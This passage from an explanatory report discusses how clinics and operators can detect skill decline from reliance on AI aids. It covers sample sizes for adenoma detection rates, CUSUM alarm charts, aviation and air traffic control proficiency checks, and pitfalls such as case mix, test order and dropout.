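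Mistakes in this arithmetic can undermine a careful trial. Pedersen and colleagues studied two groups of Norwegian doctors, one experienced and one inexperienced, and wanted 80% power to detect a rise from 30% to 35% in each. They calculated that each group needed 688 procedures per phase, but the formula above gives about 1,370. With 688, one group alone has about a 50% chance of detecting the rise, so their figure would be enough only if they pooled the two groups. They later increased the planned total from 4,128 procedures to 5,000, but the inexperienced doctors did only 476 in the last phase.

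Showing that a skill has not declined takes more cases still. A non-significant result can mean that there was no fall or that the study was too small to detect one. A clinic needs about 2,800 procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than three points when nothing has changed. Trattner recommends choosing such a margin before the results arrive.

Counting every adenoma, rather than just whether the doctor found any, might reduce these numbers. MacKenzie and colleagues calculated that with 200 procedures in each period, a change between 26% and 36% in the ADR would reach significance 61% of the time, and the matching change in adenomas per colonoscopy would do so 69% of the time. But they assumed that adenomas occur independently. At an ADR of 28.4%, that assumption implies about 0.33 adenomas per colonoscopy, but the Polish doctors found 0.54 because some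 patients have several. This clustering makes the count noisier, as the Polish results showed.

Testing doctors on recorded cases reduces the number of cases needed even more. In about seven in ten live procedures, the doctor finds no adenoma, and nobody knows whether she missed one or the patient had none. With a video clip of a known growth, it is always clear whether she missed it. Suppose a doctor recognises 80% of such growths before using the software and 63% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth, similar to the one in Poland. About 110 of these clips in each test would be enough to detect the fall, plus some clips without growths so that she cannot assume there is always something to find. An individual doctor could complete each test in an afternoon.

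### Watching for a decline case by case

A clinic that compares one year with the next may discover a decline a year late. Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitoring updates a score after every case and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set level. In simulations reported in *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, a chart of periodic rates took an average of 23 quarters to detect a change in how often doctors ordered unnecessary bone scans, compared with 6.7 quarters for one type of CUSUM chart and 5.5 for a moving average that gave more weight to recent cases.

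To set up the score, the clinic chooses an accepted rate and an unacceptable one. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the standard weights, which depend on how much likelier each result is at the unacceptable rate than at the accepted one. With an accepted detection rate of 28% and an unacceptable one of 22%, the steps are

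no adenoma found: ln(0.78 / 0.72) = +0.080

adenoma found: ln(0.22 / 0.28) = −0.241

new score = the old score plus the step, or 0 if the sum is negative.

One finding cancels out about three procedures without one, so the score tends to climb if the doctor finds adenomas in fewer than about 25% of patients. Ten procedures might go like this:

| Procedure | Adenoma found? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.080 |
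| 2 | No | 0.160 |
| 3 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | No | 0.080 |
| 5 | No | 0.160 |
| 6 | No | 0.240 |
| 7 | No | 0.320 |
| 8 | No | 0.400 |
| 9 | Yes | 0.159 |
| 10 | No | 0.239 |

At the third procedure the sum would be −0.081, so the score stops at zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, explain that without this floor a doctor could build up credit during a good period, and a later decline would have to use up that credit before anyone noticed. They simulated surgeons with an expected death rate of 10% and gave each six deaths in a row after more than 90 patients. Soon afterwards, the score with a floor was above its alarm level in every simulation, compared with 32% of simulations for a running total without a floor.

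The clinic has to choose the alarm level. With a lower level, it detects a decline sooner but also wrongly flags more doctors. The table gives the average number of procedures before an alarm, using the steps above and a starting score of zero, and converts it into time for a doctor who does 90 unaided procedures a year.

| Alarm level | Procedures until a false alarm, if the rate is still 28% | Procedures until a true alarm, if the rate has fallen to 22% |
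|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 100 (13 months) | About 50 (6 months) |
| 2 | About 560 (6 years) | About 135 (18 months) |
| 3 | About 2,000 (22 years) | About 235 (2 years 7 months) |

None of these alarm levels works well for one doctor. A level of 1 would give an unchanged doctor a false alarm almost every year, while a level of 3 would leave a real decline unnoticed for more than two years. Larger declines show up faster. If the doctor's rate halved to 14%, the alarm would sound at a level of 2 after about 55 procedures, or seven months.

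The table's estimates are also optimistic, because only procedures done without the software count. A doctor who uses it for three-quarters of her patients does about 22 unaided procedures a year, so with an alarm level of 2, she would take six years to set off a true alarm. Charts of live work are of little use for individual doctors who nearly always have the software, so their clinics need recorded cases or a simulator.

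A shared chart for a group of doctors collects cases much faster. The four Polish clinics together did about 265 unaided procedures a month before they got the software. At that pace, a chart with an alarm level of 3 would detect a fall to 22% in a little under a month and raise a false alarm every seven or eight months. After an alarm, the clinics would have to find out whether the whole group had declined or only a few doctors.

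A clinic can set its alarm by fixing the chance of a false alarm within a year, rather than the average time between false alarms. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulate many years of acceptable work, note the highest score in each and set the alarm so that only 5% of those years, for example, exceed it. This method gives large and small hospitals the same risk of a false alarm, but it cannot make up for a lack of data. In simulated small hospitals with seven relevant patients a year, most deteriorations did not trigger an alarm within the year.

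The steps should also account for differences between patients, such as age. If the clinic uses the Polish rates for patients aged 60 or over (35.6%) and younger ones (14.8%) as the accepted rates and looks for the same proportional fall in the odds, a procedure without a finding adds 0.103 to the score for an older patient and 0.042 for a younger one. Without this adjustment, a doctor who started seeing younger patients could set off an alarm even if their skill hadn't changed.

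Few doctors will find a score of 1.7 meaningful. Cordier and colleagues recommend combining the alarm with a running total of the difference between observed and expected results. A doctor could then see that she had found adenomas in 22 of her last 100 patients when the clinic expected 28. Some hospitals already use cumulative sums to monitor experienced doctors. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* describes a chart for senior physicians who collect eggs for fertility treatment. Its alarm level gives a 1.7% risk of wrongly declaring a doctor's work inadequate.

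### Tests that already exist

Aviation has the most developed system of recurrent checks. Under the rule reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, US airline captains must have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months and, in the past 6 months, must have passed another check or completed an approved simulator course. A separate rule, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, requires pilots to have flown in the previous 90 days, but this tracks practice and doesn't test skill.

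The closest precedent for testing people with and without an aid applies to smaller commercial operators, such as charter companies. Some of their captains may fly with an autopilot in place of a second pilot. eCFR's *§ 135.297 Pilot in command* requires these captains to show that they can fly on instruments, talk to controllers and follow complex instructions both with the autopilot and without it. They must repeat the autopilot part once a year and the general instrument check every six months. A hospital could use nearly the same rule for a radiologist and her software. The rule does not include a third test with the autopilot on and doing the wrong thing.

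Ordinary checks can hide a decline in skill because pilots prepare for them. Airlines in the Advanced Qualification Program therefore also use a "First Look", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines as an assessment of selected flight tasks before any briefing, training or practice on them in that session. One purpose is to detect trends of declining proficiency caused partly by the time between training sessions. If pilots' first attempts at a manoeuvre get worse from year to year, the airline can shorten that interval, even if everyone still passes after practice.

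A pass mark can also hide a decline, since a pilot who goes from excellent to barely adequate passes both times. Trainee air traffic controllers in the UK receive finer grades. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-month basic course, an early stage of training for a licence, at NATS, the main British air traffic control company. Instructors grade trainees on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors, each on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved".

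Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises, but NATS keeps the final test exercises hidden so nobody can rehearse them. There is no fixed pass mark. Instructors write detailed reports, and an assessor looks for repeated errors or flawed technique. These would count for more than one small slip.

Carvell and colleagues adapted this assessment for AI agents that control simulated traffic. A control centre could use the same exercises to grade a controller alone, the AI alone and the two together. Comparing the scores would show whether a better joint score came from the crew or only from the AI.

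The researchers also checked whether instructors agree with one another by having at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by AI agents. Anyone who uses expert grades to measure decay needs a similar check, because a stricter assessor in the second year would make every controller seem to have got worse. One precaution is to record both years' sessions and have the same assessors grade them in random order, without knowing which year each session came from.

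Trattner's 2026 protocol measures what people carry over from checking online claims with AI to checking them alone. Most of the steps would suit scans or traffic problems equally well. After a baseline test, researchers randomly assign people to four groups. One group sees the AI's verdict first. Another sees the evidence and must judge the claim before the verdict appears. A third practises without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated for the same length of time. A week or two later, everyone judges new claims without AI.

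The protocol uses two measures. Trattner calls them the epistemic transfer effect and the tool-removal cost:

transfer effect = later unaided score after AI practice − later unaided score after a comparison activity

removal cost = score with the AI on − score with the AI off, soon after practice.

Suppose that people later tested alone score 70% if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised without it and 60% if they did the unrelated activity. Suppose also that having the AI on adds 20 points. The transfer effect is then zero compared with ordinary practice and +10 points compared with no practice. People learned as much with the AI as they did working alone, but a manager who saw only the 20-point drop when someone switched it off might conclude that it had made them dependent.

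The protocol alone does not show deskilling. To show it in experienced operators, researchers would have to add a baseline test of matching difficulty and wait months instead of a week or two. They would also have trouble finding a group that doesn't practice, since working controllers cannot stop for half a year. Trattner has not yet tested whether the protocol's categories predict anything useful outside an experiment.

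### How a test can mislead

If the second set of scans is harder than the first, everyone appears to have declined, including the people who never had the aid. To prevent this, half the operators can take set A first and the other half set B first.

In live work, a change in the mix of patients has the same effect. At the Polish rates for older and younger patients, a clinic whose share of patients aged 60 or over dropped from 60% to 45% would see its ADR fall from 27.3% to 24.2%, even if every doctor searched as before. If this is the cause, the rate holds steady within each age group while the overall rate falls.

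The order of testing can also create a false decline. In a trial that Trattner uses to illustrate the protocol, people judged four claims with AI and then four without it. Accuracy dropped from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. Because the unaided claims always came last, tiredness or practice may have affected the size of the drop, and Trattner does not treat it as a measure of the effect of removing AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising the order, and can check for tiredness by seeing whether scores also fall during an entirely unaided session.

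People who suspect their skills have declined may avoid the next test, which makes the group look better than it is. Of the 552 people in the same trial, 474 came back for the delayed test. Researchers should compare the baseline scores of those who did and didn't return. Similar scores are only partly reassuring, because the people who stayed away may have declined since. An employer can hold the test during normal working hours and try to reach everyone.

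Frequent testing may preserve the skill it is meant to measure. A hospital that tests its radiologists every month without the software might find no decay and conclude that the software is harmless, when in fact the monthly tests had kept the radiologists in practice. The hospital could check by testing a randomly chosen group only at the end of the year. If that group does worse than the others, the monthly tests were helping, and the hospital has a good reason to continue them.

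Operators can also learn to do well on the measure without doing the job well. Under the ADR, a doctor gets full credit for the first adenoma in a patient and none for the second, which MacKenzie and colleagues call "one and done". A doctor who relaxes after the first finding can keep a steady ADR while leaving other growths behind. This would show as a fall in adenomas per colonoscopy, or per patient with at least one, so a clinic should also track one of these measures, although they are noisier.
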